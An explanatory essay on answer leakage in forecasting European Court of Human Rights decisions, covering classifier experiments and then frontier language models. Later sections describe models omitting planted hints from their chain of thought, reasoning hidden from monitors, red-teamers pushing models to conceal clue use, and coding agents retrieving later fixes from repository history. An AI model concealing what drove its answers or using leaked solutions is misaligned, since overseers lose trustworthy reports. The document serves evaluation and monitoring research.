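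This is good evidence that scores on judgments overstate how well a program could forecast decisions. It is weaker evidence that the Court's wording reveals the result, because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. The most important may be that many of the "no violation" texts seem to come from another type of document.

### Pairing the two texts

The researchers ran the experiment for five test years, training each time on cases decided before the test year. They balanced the training sets by dropping the oldest violation cases and left the test sets unbalanced.

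The comparison included three classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) uses phrases of up to five words from the whole text. H-BERT, a transformer, uses only the first eight facts. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents, uses only the first 512 tokens, about a fifth of an average facts section.

Some pairs match imperfectly because the Court sometimes merges several communicated applications into one judgment, in which case the researchers kept one of the communicated cases at random. If two prisoners' applications are merged and only one prisoner wins, the label is "violation" even when the communicated case in the data belongs to the prisoner who lost. This puts forecasting at a slight disadvantage, because the communicated case covers only one of the prisoners and the judgment covers both.

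The table shows macro-F1 for each test year.

| Classifier and text | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM, communicated case | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| SVM, final facts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| H-BERT, communicated case | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| H-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| LEGAL-BERT, communicated case | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
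| LEGAL-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Training cases | 640 | 976 | 1,386 | 1,806 | 2,264 |
| Test cases | 447 | 503 | 519 | 540 | 509 |

The 2019 result that people usually quote is not typical. In 2019, the best score on the final facts was 27 points above the best score on communicated cases, compared with 16 to 19 points from 2016 to 2018 and almost no difference in 2020.

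The SVM's forecasts scored 0.64 with 640 training cases and 0.61 with 2,264, so collecting more communicated cases would probably not close the gap.

### Always answering "violation"

Because the test sets are unbalanced, always predicting the more common label can be fairly accurate. In 2020 this majority baseline reached 67 percent accuracy, higher than all three forecasting classifiers. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the years with published counts of each label.

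| Test year | Always "violation" | SVM forecast | H-BERT forecast | LEGAL-BERT forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 60 | 68 | 68 | 66 |
| 2019 | 58 | 67 | 65 | 61 |
| 2020 | 67 | 65 | 62 | 60 |

In 2020, the classifiers still beat the rule on macro-F1, scoring 0.57 to 0.61 against 0.40. Because they were trained on balanced cases, they treated both outcomes as equally likely, which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the test cases are violations. Someone who cared mainly about accuracy could adjust for this by requiring stronger evidence before predicting "no violation". Even in the better years, though, the gain in accuracy over the rule was at most about nine points.

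### Text length and longer phrases

The final facts averaged about 2,000 words and the communicated cases about 1,800, so the classifiers might have done better on the final facts because they had more text. Medvedeva and colleagues tested this by cutting words from the middle of each facts section until it was about as long as the communicated case. The SVM then scored 0.77, 0.83 and 0.61 for 2018, 2019 and 2020, against 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 on the full text. They concluded that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. But the test rules out only length as an explanation, because the shortened facts were still a different kind of text from the communicated cases and still included the state's side.

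The researchers examined the 100 phrases with the largest weights. These averaged 2.5 words on the final facts and 1.4 on communicated cases, with examples such as "public prosecutor" and "minor offences". Longer phrases suggest that the classifier picked up stock wording. A six-word stock phrase breaks down into 20 overlapping phrases of one to five words, which also average 2.5 words, so a handful of formulas could fill much of the list. The averages don't show whether such formulas come from the judges' view of the case or only from the document's template.

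### Two types of document behind the labels

The template matters because the researchers counted applications as "no violation" when the Court had rejected them on their merits. The Court doesn't write a judgment in such cases, so the late text presumably came from its admissibility decisions. The dataset the researchers released does include facts extracted from such decisions.

Admissibility decisions probably made up a large share of the "no violation" cases. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Overview 1959-2019* (2020), 84 percent of the Court's judgments since 1959 found at least one violation. If the same rate held in the 2019 test set, which has 311 violation cases, about 59 judgments would have found no violation (311 × 16 ÷ 84). The set has 229 "no violation" cases, so about 170 of them, or three quarters, would be admissibility decisions.

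On these estimates, a rule that predicts "violation" for every judgment and "no violation" for every admissibility decision would be right in 311 + 170 = 481 of the 540 cases, or 89 percent. On the final facts that year, H-BERT's accuracy was 92 percent and LEGAL-BERT's was 90. For 2018 the rule would also score 89 percent, while the two transformers scored 84 and 87. Much of their apparent skill could therefore come from distinguishing judgments from admissibility decisions.

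A classifier can do this if the two kinds of facts section open differently. They did in the 2019 dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues, where a stock sentence containing the word "represented" was a sign of an inadmissible application. LEGAL-BERT's results fit this explanation. It processed only the opening of each text, which tends to cover the procedure and the applicant, and still scored 0.90 on the final facts for 2019. On communicated cases it was the weakest of the three classifiers in every year. Cutting the middle out of the facts would also have left such an opening intact, which may be why it did not hurt the SVM's performance.

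Communicated cases can't contain this cue, because the Court writes them before it decides whether the application is admissible.

### The reversal in 2020

Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the 2020 results. They checked the length of the texts, the vocabulary, the mix of states and the number of rulings, found nothing unusual, and treated the year as an anomaly.

On the final facts, the classifiers correctly labelled 90 to 93 percent of the "no violation" cases but only 38 to 46 percent of the violations. H-BERT labelled about 212 of the 342 violations "no violation". Forecasts for the same cases were only slightly worse than in other years, so the disputes probably hadn't become much harder to predict. It seems more likely that the Court's final documents had changed.

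The change may have come from a new method for drafting judgments and decisions, which the foreword to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2019* (2020) mentions. The method came into force on 1 October 2019 and was to be fully operational in 2020. This connection is a guess, because the foreword doesn't describe the method, and Medvedeva and colleagues say that the format stayed the same. But if the Court began to put the sentence about the applicant's lawyer in the facts section of its judgments, a classifier that had learned to associate this sentence with "no violation" would mislabel many violations, which is the error that occurred.

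The released dataset covers documents up to 2020, so anyone could check this by counting how many judgments from each year have "represented by" in the facts section. If the count jumps in 2020, the high scores of earlier years depended heavily on the template.

The same thing could happen with later data. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2021* describes a much more concise format for cases before committees of three judges, which began as a two-year trial on 1 September 2021. An evaluator who trains on older judgments and tests on newer ones should check accuracy separately for each label, because a sudden fall on one label suggests that the documents have changed.

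### Other causes of the gap

The type of document probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Medvedeva and colleagues emphasise leaked wording, which lawyers have reason to expect. Santosh and colleagues, for instance, describe how the Court may highlight the authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it doesn't. The 2021 experiment can't show how much leaked wording contributes, because every late text that contains it also has the template of its document type.

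The early document also lacks information that emerges later. When it is written, the government hasn't replied and the Court hasn't compared the two accounts. Years may pass before the ruling, and in that time a domestic court might reopen an investigation or a prison might move the applicant to a better cell. A classifier that benefits from such facts is using real evidence about the case, which a lawyer could have known shortly before the judgment. The final facts section is still the wrong source for them, because the Court selected and worded the facts there.

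The third possible cause is that the communicated case gives only the applicant's side. Medvedeva and colleagues see a sign of this in their forecasts, which were better for violations than for non-violations. In 2019, the SVM had an F1 of 0.73 on violations and 0.57 on non-violations. But F1 tends to be higher for the more common label, and tossing a coin would have scored 0.54 on violations and 0.46 on non-violations.

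Recall is a better measure here because the mix of labels doesn't affect it. The SVM found 77 percent of the violations and 53 percent of the non-violations, so it did lean towards the applicant. H-BERT found 63 percent of the violations and 67 percent of the non-violations, which shows no lean towards the applicant.

The lean toward "violation" could also come from how the researchers balanced the training cases. They dropped the oldest violations, so the remaining violations are more recent on average than the non-violations. A classifier that learned to associate recent years or new laws with violations would predict "violation" too often on new cases, even if every communicated case were fair to the state. One-sidedness is still a plausible cause, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

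Communicated cases are also easier to forecast from than the texts most forecasters have. Court staff write them in a standard format, in English or French, and only for complaints the Court has chosen to communicate. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from other early sources to be harder still. Their 0.64 is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well someone could forecast from an application form.

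### A design that separates the causes

The easiest next step, which requires no new documents, would be to drop the admissibility decisions and compare violations with true non-violations, all from judgments. By the estimate above, the test years 2018 to 2020 contain only about 180 true non-violations, but that is enough to see whether a score near 0.9 falls to 0.7.

The researcher could then train a classifier on one text and test it on the other. The table gives H-BERT's 2019 scores for the two combinations of training and test text that Medvedeva and colleagues ran, and lists what the other two would help to find out.

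| | Test on communicated cases | Test on final facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on communicated cases | 0.64 | Whether the final facts contain more information about the dispute |
| Train on final facts | Whether what the classifier learned applies to early documents | 0.92 |

A classifier trained only on communicated cases cannot have learned how the Court writes once it has a result in mind. If it did much better on the final facts than on communicated cases, the final facts would probably contain more evidence about the dispute. Training on the final facts and testing on communicated cases checks whether a classifier relies on patterns found only in the later documents. If it did no better than chance, most of what it had learned would be useless for forecasting.

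High scores in the crossed combinations would be more informative than low ones. A change of format tends to lower a classifier's scores, so a low score could result from missing cues or from the unfamiliar format. Retesting on communicated cases rewritten in the layout of a judgment would help distinguish these two explanations.

Crossing the two versions can't separate the effect of one-sidedness from the effect of missing detail, because the communicated case is both one-sided and incomplete. Separating them requires a third version of each case, made from the parties' full submissions. The researcher could then run the same classifier on increasingly complete texts of the same cases and see where the score rises. The scores in this table are invented.

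| Text | Macro-F1 | What this step adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communicated case | 0.64 | |
| Applicant's full papers | 0.67 | Detail, from one side |
| Both sides' full papers | 0.73 | The state's account |
| Final facts, with openings and numbering made uniform | 0.80 | The Court's findings, selection and wording |
| Final facts as published | 0.92 | The type of document |

Here the type of document explains 12 of the 28 points, the state's account explains six, and the Court's own contribution explains seven. The Court's seven points still combine legitimate findings on disputed facts with slanted wording, and the researcher would need paired edits to separate the two. The causes may also overlap, and if they do, taking the steps in another order would give somewhat different shares.

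The submissions take the most work to collect, because a researcher has to request the files from the Court's archives and translate many of them. But Medvedeva and McBride require documents from before the ruling only for the test set, so a few hundred files might be enough if communicated cases serve as the training data.

### What other forecasters could see

Other studies that forecast decisions used different documents and courts. The table lists the scores that Medvedeva and colleagues and Medvedeva and McBride report for these studies.

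| Prediction | What the program could see | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a US bar association investigates a complaint about a lawyer | The complaint | Weighted F1 0.52 |
| The same | The complaint, metadata and codes from the intake staff | Weighted F1 0.70 |
| US class actions | The plaintiff's claims | Accuracy 67% |
| Motions in US civil cases | The complaint | Accuracy 61% |
| US court rulings | Legal briefs | MCC 0.48 |
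| Appeals in Brazilian federal courts | The lower court's decision | MCC 0.37 |
| German tax appeals | The lower court's decision | F1 0.57 |
| US asylum decisions | Coded variables, with weather and news trends | Accuracy 79% |
| US Supreme Court rulings | Coded variables | Accuracy 70% |
| The same | Coded variables and the oral argument | Accuracy 74% |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. If both outcomes are equally common and the program makes the same number of mistakes on each, an MCC of m corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + m) ÷ 2. On that assumption, the accuracy would be roughly 74 percent for the briefs and 68 percent for the Brazilian appeals.

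These studies can't be fairly ranked by score, because the table has no majority baselines and the courts differ in how often each side wins. The asylum model scored highest, at 79 percent, without using the applicants' own stories, but if judges refuse most claims, that may be only a small improvement on always predicting refusal.

Two of the courts appear twice, and both times the score was higher when the program had information from a later stage. The bar association's staff codes raised the score by 15 points, on top of three from other metadata. At the Supreme Court, the oral argument seems to have added about four points, though different researchers built the two models. Both kinds of information exist before the decision, so using them is not leakage. These gains suggest that part of the Strasbourg gap is the difference between an early forecast and a late one.

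A lower court's ruling is an unusual input because it contains hindsight about its own result but not about the appeal. The first judge wrote the facts to support that result, which may make the ruling look sounder than it was. The main problem is selection. Medvedeva and McBride point out that many cases that could go to appeal never do, so a program trained on appeals may mislead a client who is still deciding whether to appeal. According to the Brazilian paper's title, its model did better than human experts, which suggests that the task is also hard for people.

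However, a modest score does not prove that a test is free of leakage from the decision. In the Indian experiment by Nigam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 of 0.70 on facts taken directly from the final judgments, about the same as the programs in the table achieved with documents from before the ruling.

### Three accuracy figures for one website

The best-documented accuracy figure for JURI Says, the website that forecasts Strasbourg decisions, is 75 percent. It comes from the paper that introduced the site, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020), which also charts monthly accuracy over the previous two years. The 2021 paper cites the same work but gives "around 70%" without explaining the change. The lower figure may be loose rounding, or an average that includes later months, since COHUBICOL found that accuracy fluctuated a lot. The SVM in the 2021 experiment, which scored 65 to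 68 percent, is a separate system.

JURI Says had some advantages over the 2021 classifier. It retrained every month instead of once per test year, and it had more training data because the researchers added the facts sections of cases from the past ten years that the Court had never communicated. COHUBICOL's review describes the system as trained only on communicated cases, which doesn't match the 2020 paper. The training set included late texts while the test set had only early ones, which is half of a crossed design. But the researchers don't report what the site would have scored without the extra texts, so we can't tell whether they helped.

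The difference may also come from the mix of cases. In 2018 and 2019, the SVM was eight or nine points better than always answering "violation". If two thirds of the cases on JURI Says were violations, as in the 2020 test set, 75 percent accuracy would also be about eight points better than that baseline. To settle this, the site would need to show the majority baseline for each month.

Newer language models don't seem to have changed the results much. Fernandes (2025), in *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights’ Decisions*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on summaries of communicated cases and reached 73 percent accuracy, with a recall of 81 percent and an F1 of 0.78 on violations. These figures imply that about 60 percent of the test cases were violations. Always answering "violation" would then give an accuracy of about 60 percent and an F1 of 0.75, so the model beats that baseline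 by much more in accuracy than in F1. Fernandes calls the texts "petitions" and describes them as available at filing, but a case is communicated only after the applicant files. The result therefore applies to a later stage than the early triage that the thesis proposes.

### Predicting the facts before the ruling

A forecaster who doesn't have the court's findings of fact could use a program to try to predict them first. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Legal Fact Prediction* on 657 civil cases from China. One model uses the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence to predict the facts the judge will find. A second step predicts the judgment from the claims and those predicted facts, and in the experiments it also received the evidence.

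One of their examples concerns a restaurant's lease. The landlord claimed 142,082 yuan and said the tenant was still there on 7 July. The tenant produced a closure application and a chat record to show that the restaurant had left on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and still owed rent for June, and awarded 35,752 yuan for rent and fees. A program that receives the judge's finding about July doesn't have to resolve the conflicting evidence about when the tenant left.

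The models classified each claim as "fully supported", "partially supported" or "rejected". The table shows the percentage accuracy of the two strongest models and the average accuracy of the four general-purpose models.

| Input | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 50.7 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 51.5 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| The court's facts | 55.8 | 56.4 | 50.5 |

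Liu and colleagues correctly report that predicting the facts first closes 38.5 percent of the performance gap between models given the evidence and models given the court's findings. But the gap averages only 3.7 points, and the improvement is 1.4 points. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 631 of the 1,630 claims, or 39 percent, so none of these models was very good at the task, even with the court's findings.

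The gap is far smaller than the one in Strasbourg. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues prompted existing language models instead of training them on these judgments, so the models could not learn which phrases go with which result in this collection. Another is that GPT-4o extracted the claims and evidence from the judgments, and people then reviewed them, so the supposedly early text describes the evidence as the judge did. This probably makes the evidence-only scores too high and the gap too small.

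The experiment also showed that predictions can depend on the order in which the two sides' evidence is presented. In the cases where both parties had submitted evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 18 percent of them when the defendant's evidence came last, but in only 2 percent when the plaintiff's came last. The plaintiff actually lost every claim in 17 percent. A test that uses both parties' full submissions should therefore run each case in both orders and count how many predictions change.

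## Detecting leaked answers in frontier language models

A support vector machine trained on Strasbourg judgments predicts a case's outcome from the text of that case alone. A frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may have been trained on the ruling itself, because courts publish their decisions and developers train these models on much of the public web. It can also infer a result from hints too subtle for a word-counting classifier, and justify its answer in fluent legal prose without mentioning the phrase that led to it.

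### Rulings the model has already read

Memorisation occurs when a language model recalls a decision from its training data instead of inferring it from the text in the prompt. It can happen even if the ruling is deleted from the prompt, because the model may recognise the dispute from the remaining facts. In early experiments for their study of GPT-5.4, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially popular, heavily discussed ones. For example, a model could correctly predict the outcome of *Axel Springer AG v. Germany*, a much-cited judgment on press freedom, from the name alone.

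The standard check uses the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model can't have memorised a ruling that the court published later. But a fall in accuracy after the cutoff isn't enough to show memorisation, because the newer cases may simply be harder. The evaluator therefore needs a second model whose training covers both periods:

memorisation ≈ (old − new, for a model that could have read only the old decisions) − (old − new, for a model that could have read both)

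Suppose the first model scores 80 percent on old decisions and 70 percent on new ones, while the second scores 78 and 74 percent. The second model's four-point drop suggests that the new cases are harder, which would leave six points of the first model's ten-point drop attributable to memorisation.

Ovcharov made this comparison with 4,908 European court decisions dated up to 2023 and 1,099 from 2025 on. Comparing accuracy within each task and label kept changes in the label mix over time from affecting the result. All nine models did slightly worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest, lost the most. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, whose published cutoffs (December 2023 and August 2024) come before all the 2025 decisions, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points. The other seven lost 1.9 on average, so the formula gives a memorisation effect of about 0.4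 points.

Ovcharov concludes that the decisions probably changed a little, and that the comparison limits how large the memorisation effect could be but doesn't rule it out. That seems right, but the limit is fairly loose. The 95 percent interval around each model's loss is roughly four points wide, so an effect of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. The seven other models are also a poor control group, because their cutoffs don't establish which decisions they could have read. If some of them had also read only the older decisions, subtracting their loss would remove part of the memorisation effect along with the change in difficulty.

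The result is also weak evidence about predicting outcomes, since a model gains little from remembering a decision when the text states the answer. The one outcome task gives better evidence, because a model that remembered many of the French rulings would have scored much higher than any of the nine models did.

Repeating the comparison with the label names masked would be more informative. A model that has memorized a document can fill in the missing word, so stable accuracy after masking, like Sonnet 5's, could in principle come from memorization. If so, the model should be more accurate on masked decisions from before its cutoff than on later ones.

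### Why there are so few safe cases

GPT-5.4 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so about half of the 30 cases in the study by Raina and colleagues could be in its training data. The researchers expect little memorisation, because these judgments are recent and less discussed than the famous ones. They also note that older models have many cases safely past their cutoff, but evaluators usually want to test the newest model, which has hardly any.

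The European Court of Human Rights delivered only 80 judgments that found no violation in 2025, or about 40 in six months, across every article of the Convention. With 40 cases, the margin of error on a model's recall is about 15 percentage points. An evaluator could detect a large drop in recall after the model's training cutoff, but not a drop of five points.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 human-written puzzles with community-verified answers, faces the same problem of leaked answers and plans to add new puzzles every quarter. Nine models scored between 28 and 75 percent on a shared set of 255 puzzles. Accuracy on puzzles from after the training cutoff dropped more for the weaker models than for the stronger ones. Weaker models might depend more on recall, or the newer puzzles might be harder in a way that hurts weak models most. An evaluator could separate these explanations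 by comparing models of similar strength with different training cutoffs.

Unanswered questions can distort the comparison too. The puzzle test stops a model after 600 seconds, and models time out most often on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so leaving out the timeouts inflates slow models' scores. A court test has the same problem if a model declines to predict some cases. The evaluator should report the number of missing answers separately for cases before and after the cutoff.

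A partial-input test can also check for memory without depending on a training cutoff. The evaluator gives the model only the name and application number of a case and asks who won. Beating a baseline that uses only the accused state's name would be good evidence of recall. Failing to beat it wouldn't rule recall out, because a model may recognise a case from its facts but not from its name or number.

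The paired-edit test can also help detect memorized rulings. A model that has memorized a famous ruling may still predict the original outcome after the evaluator changes the decisive fact. A model that relies only on the type of claim would do the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove recall. But if a model's answers change with the edits in recent cases and not in old, famous ones, memorization is the more likely explanation.

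### Later information that arrives through search

A case decided after the model's training cutoff is a safe test only if the model can't look up the ruling. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that tests on past questions often leak answers even when the evaluator limits web searches to pages from before the event. Sites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank results partly by what later turned out to matter. For example, a newspaper's 2023 report on an application to the European Court of Human Rights may now include a link headed "Court finds violation".

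Ovcharov avoided this by running the two Claude models in an empty working directory with every tool, extension and memory feature turned off. This is a sensible default for any court-prediction test, but it makes the test less realistic, because a lawyer would let the model search for precedents. An evaluator who wants to allow searching could give the model a collection of documents saved before the ruling instead of the live web. Testing on pending cases, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend, removes the problem altogether.

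### Planting a hint

Some leaks are in the prompt, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. If a model used an outcome cue, it might say so there. The planted-hint experiment tests how often models do:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
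3. Count how often the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Among the answers that moved, count how often the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. With four options, the evaluator can estimate how many. Suppose 40 of 100 answers move to the hinted option and eight move to one of the two remaining options. Chance would explain about four of the moves to the hinted option (8 ÷ 2), so the hint caused about 36. If the model mentions the hint in 12 of the 40 answers, the raw rate is 12/40, or 30 percent, and the corrected rate is 12/36, or 33 percent.

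This correction can't be used for a verdict with only two labels, such as "violation" and "no violation", because an answer that changes at random has no third label to move to. The evaluator instead has to run the unhinted prompt several times and measure how often the answer changes.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave two models six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. So if a model predicting a court's decision doesn't mention a phrase, that is weak evidence that the phrase had no effect on its prediction.

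### When written reasoning is still informative

METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, agreed with the result but objected to the conclusion many people drew from it. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) starts from a related test in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Researchers give the model a question that is too hard for it, plus a clue containing the answer. If the model answers correctly, it must have used the clue.

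METR ran a modified version of the test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The original questions were multiple choice, so a model could guess correctly without the clue. METR replaced them with maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to an email exchange containing a brainteaser that the model had to solve first.

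For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work out the answer without writing anything down. It called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99 percent, and classed it as requiring written reasoning if the probability was at most 1 percent. All three clues copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model. A model has little reason to write about a clue it can use without written reasoning, so its failure to mention these clues is unsurprising.

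The results differed sharply between clues that required written reasoning and trivial clues. METR examined 21,272 answers with clues that required written reasoning and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR then gave the chains of thought to another model, OpenAI's o3, which didn't see the clues and had to judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the answers that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. It still caught about 99 percent when the clues were trivial.

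These figures are impressive, but METR needed unusual conditions to get them. Without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time and kept working on the maths. METR therefore wrote a somewhat unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, which could also have made them mention the clues more often. To check, METR worked with the security company Gray Swan, whose expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing. METR reports that its findings withstood modest attempts of this kind.

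The findings probably don't transfer well to court decisions. "The claim fails" is a trivial clue, and an evaluative word such as "failed" is even less likely to require reasoning. The detector also had an advantage in mathematics. If a model is stuck on a problem and then produces the right number, the visible gap in its reasoning shows that the number came from elsewhere. A legal argument rarely has such a gap, because a competent writer can usually argue from the same facts to either result.

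Even an equally accurate detector would raise many false alarms if few predictions relied on a cue. If 50 of 1,000 predictions did, the detector would catch nearly all 50 but also flag about 36 of the other 950. Roughly two in five of its alarms would be false.

### A nudge that leaves no gap in the argument

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information could influence the many small choices a model makes when writing a chain of thought, while the text remains plausible enough that a search for logical holes finds nothing. In a freedom-of-expression case, for example, the last step is to decide whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society. A drafter's mildly critical description of the prosecutor could sway that decision, and every sentence of the model's reasoning would still be defensible.

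According to the same post, small nudges of this kind do little harm to safety monitoring, because a model couldn't carry out a complicated hostile plan through them alone. That may be true, but a small nudge towards the right answer is what an audit of a court-prediction test is meant to detect.

A model's failure to mention a hint also does not prove that its written reasoning is a sham. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the usual measure counts reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint. The published version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), reports an experiment in which unmentioned hints could still change the model's answer through its reasoning. The experiment used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For instance, a planted phrase might lead the model to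 discuss the length of a detention first, and that discussion might then decide the answer.

To test whether a suspect phrase in a court case influenced a model's prediction, an evaluator could first have the model predict the outcome with the phrase in the text. The evaluator then deletes the phrase and asks for a verdict based on the edited text and the model's original reasoning. If this verdict matches the first one but differs from the one the model reaches when it reasons afresh from the edited text, the phrase probably affected the first verdict through the reasoning. Reading the reasoning closely might then reveal which step the phrase influenced.

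### Reasoning that the evaluator cannot read

Outsiders often can't see a model's chain of thought. OpenAI bills customers for GPT-5.4's internal reasoning but returns at most a short summary of it. In the study by Raina and colleagues, the model's internal reasoning averaged between 1,709 and 3,550 tokens per case, depending on the prompt, which was longer than its visible answer in every setting. The summary was empty in 50, 20 and 7 percent of cases under the three prompts.

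The law students therefore rated the assessment that the model wrote for its reader, and Raina and colleagues warn that the reasons stated there may not be the ones that produced the decision. They compare the model's hidden reasoning to the Court's secret deliberations. The comparison works for grading an argument but not for detecting leakage, because a cue that leaked the answer would influence the decision during the hidden reasoning.

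With thousands of cases, another language model will usually have to read the reasoning. In the same study, three language models agreed with the students 96 to 98 percent of the time on whether a given step of the legal test appeared in an answer. Their ratings of how thoroughly the answer carried out the steps had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average rating, although the models agreed with each other somewhat more. A model can probably check whether an answer quotes a suspicious phrase, but it would be rash to trust its opinion on whether the argument depended on that phrase.

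### Models that need to write less down

METR's results depend on the assumption that a model has to write down hard reasoning in order to do it, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to an overseer: solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains.

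The first ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. Developers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a text sample, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and that some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, and training on text written by other models could increase the second ability.

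OpenAI's team calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity in a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. draganover also asks every frontier laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without a chain of thought.

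Such figures would help an auditor of court predictions see how much a given model could work out without writing down its reasoning. Weighing a few suggestive phrases in a judgment is presumably much easier than the maths problems in METR's test, so frontier models may already do it without mentioning the phrases. Editing the text and checking whether the answer changes avoids this difficulty, because the method works the same way whether or not the model explains itself.

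*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes three types of test for measuring how well an overseer can follow a model's reasoning, one of which intervenes on the input. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a later release of the test sets, adds a filter for noisy cases that would also be useful with court decisions. Suppose an evaluator runs each case ten times with a cue and ten times without it, then keeps the cases where the cue seemed to change the answer. In some of these cases, the model will have been undecided and the answers will have differed by chance. The filter is based on cross-fitting, which uses one part of the runs to choose the cases and another part to measure the effect.

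*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. If several checks on the written reasoning fail at once, it suggests looking for the earliest failure. In a court test, improving the model that reads the reasoning would not help if the reasoning never contained the cue.

### Coding tests that contain the fix

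Answers also leak in programming benchmarks, where researchers have measured the problem more thoroughly than in law. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a bug report and the code from a real software project. The model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The bugs are old, so correct fixes already exist, much as the ruling already exists when a researcher "predicts" a decided case.

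*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined the problems solved by SWE-Agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4. In 32.67 percent of the successful fixes, the bug report or its comments contained the solution. Another 31.08 percent passed only because the tests were too weak. Excluding these problems lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. Current models are much stronger and would solve many of the remaining problems, but the drop still shows how much a score can depend on flaws in the test.

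The project's history can contain the fix as well. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of the benchmark, sometimes searched the repository's records and found the later change that fixed the bug. The organisers then had to remove those records from the test environment. A keyword search of the bug reports wouldn't have found this leak, because the answer was in a part of the environment that nobody had thought of as input. A test on court decisions could leak in the same way if the model has a search tool, or if someone has left the judgment in a folder of case files.

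OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce from memory the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems.

If a bug report suggests a fix, a programmer would have had that suggestion too, so it is legitimate information, although it makes the problem a poor test of programming. A fix in the code's later history didn't exist when the programmer started work, so no legitimate use of the model could depend on it. A communicated case that hints at the result is like a fix suggested in the bug report, and the facts section of a judgment is like a fix in the later history.

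### One right answer or the same answer every time

A model that understands why a case came out as it did should answer correctly every time, including on small variations of the case. Frontier models are less consistent than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, in families of four closely related versions, that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family.

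Across all 18 models, the share of families a model solved at least once exceeded the share it solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 points. These gaps probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model in a panel of five had answered incorrectly. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and these matter little when testing models on legal text.

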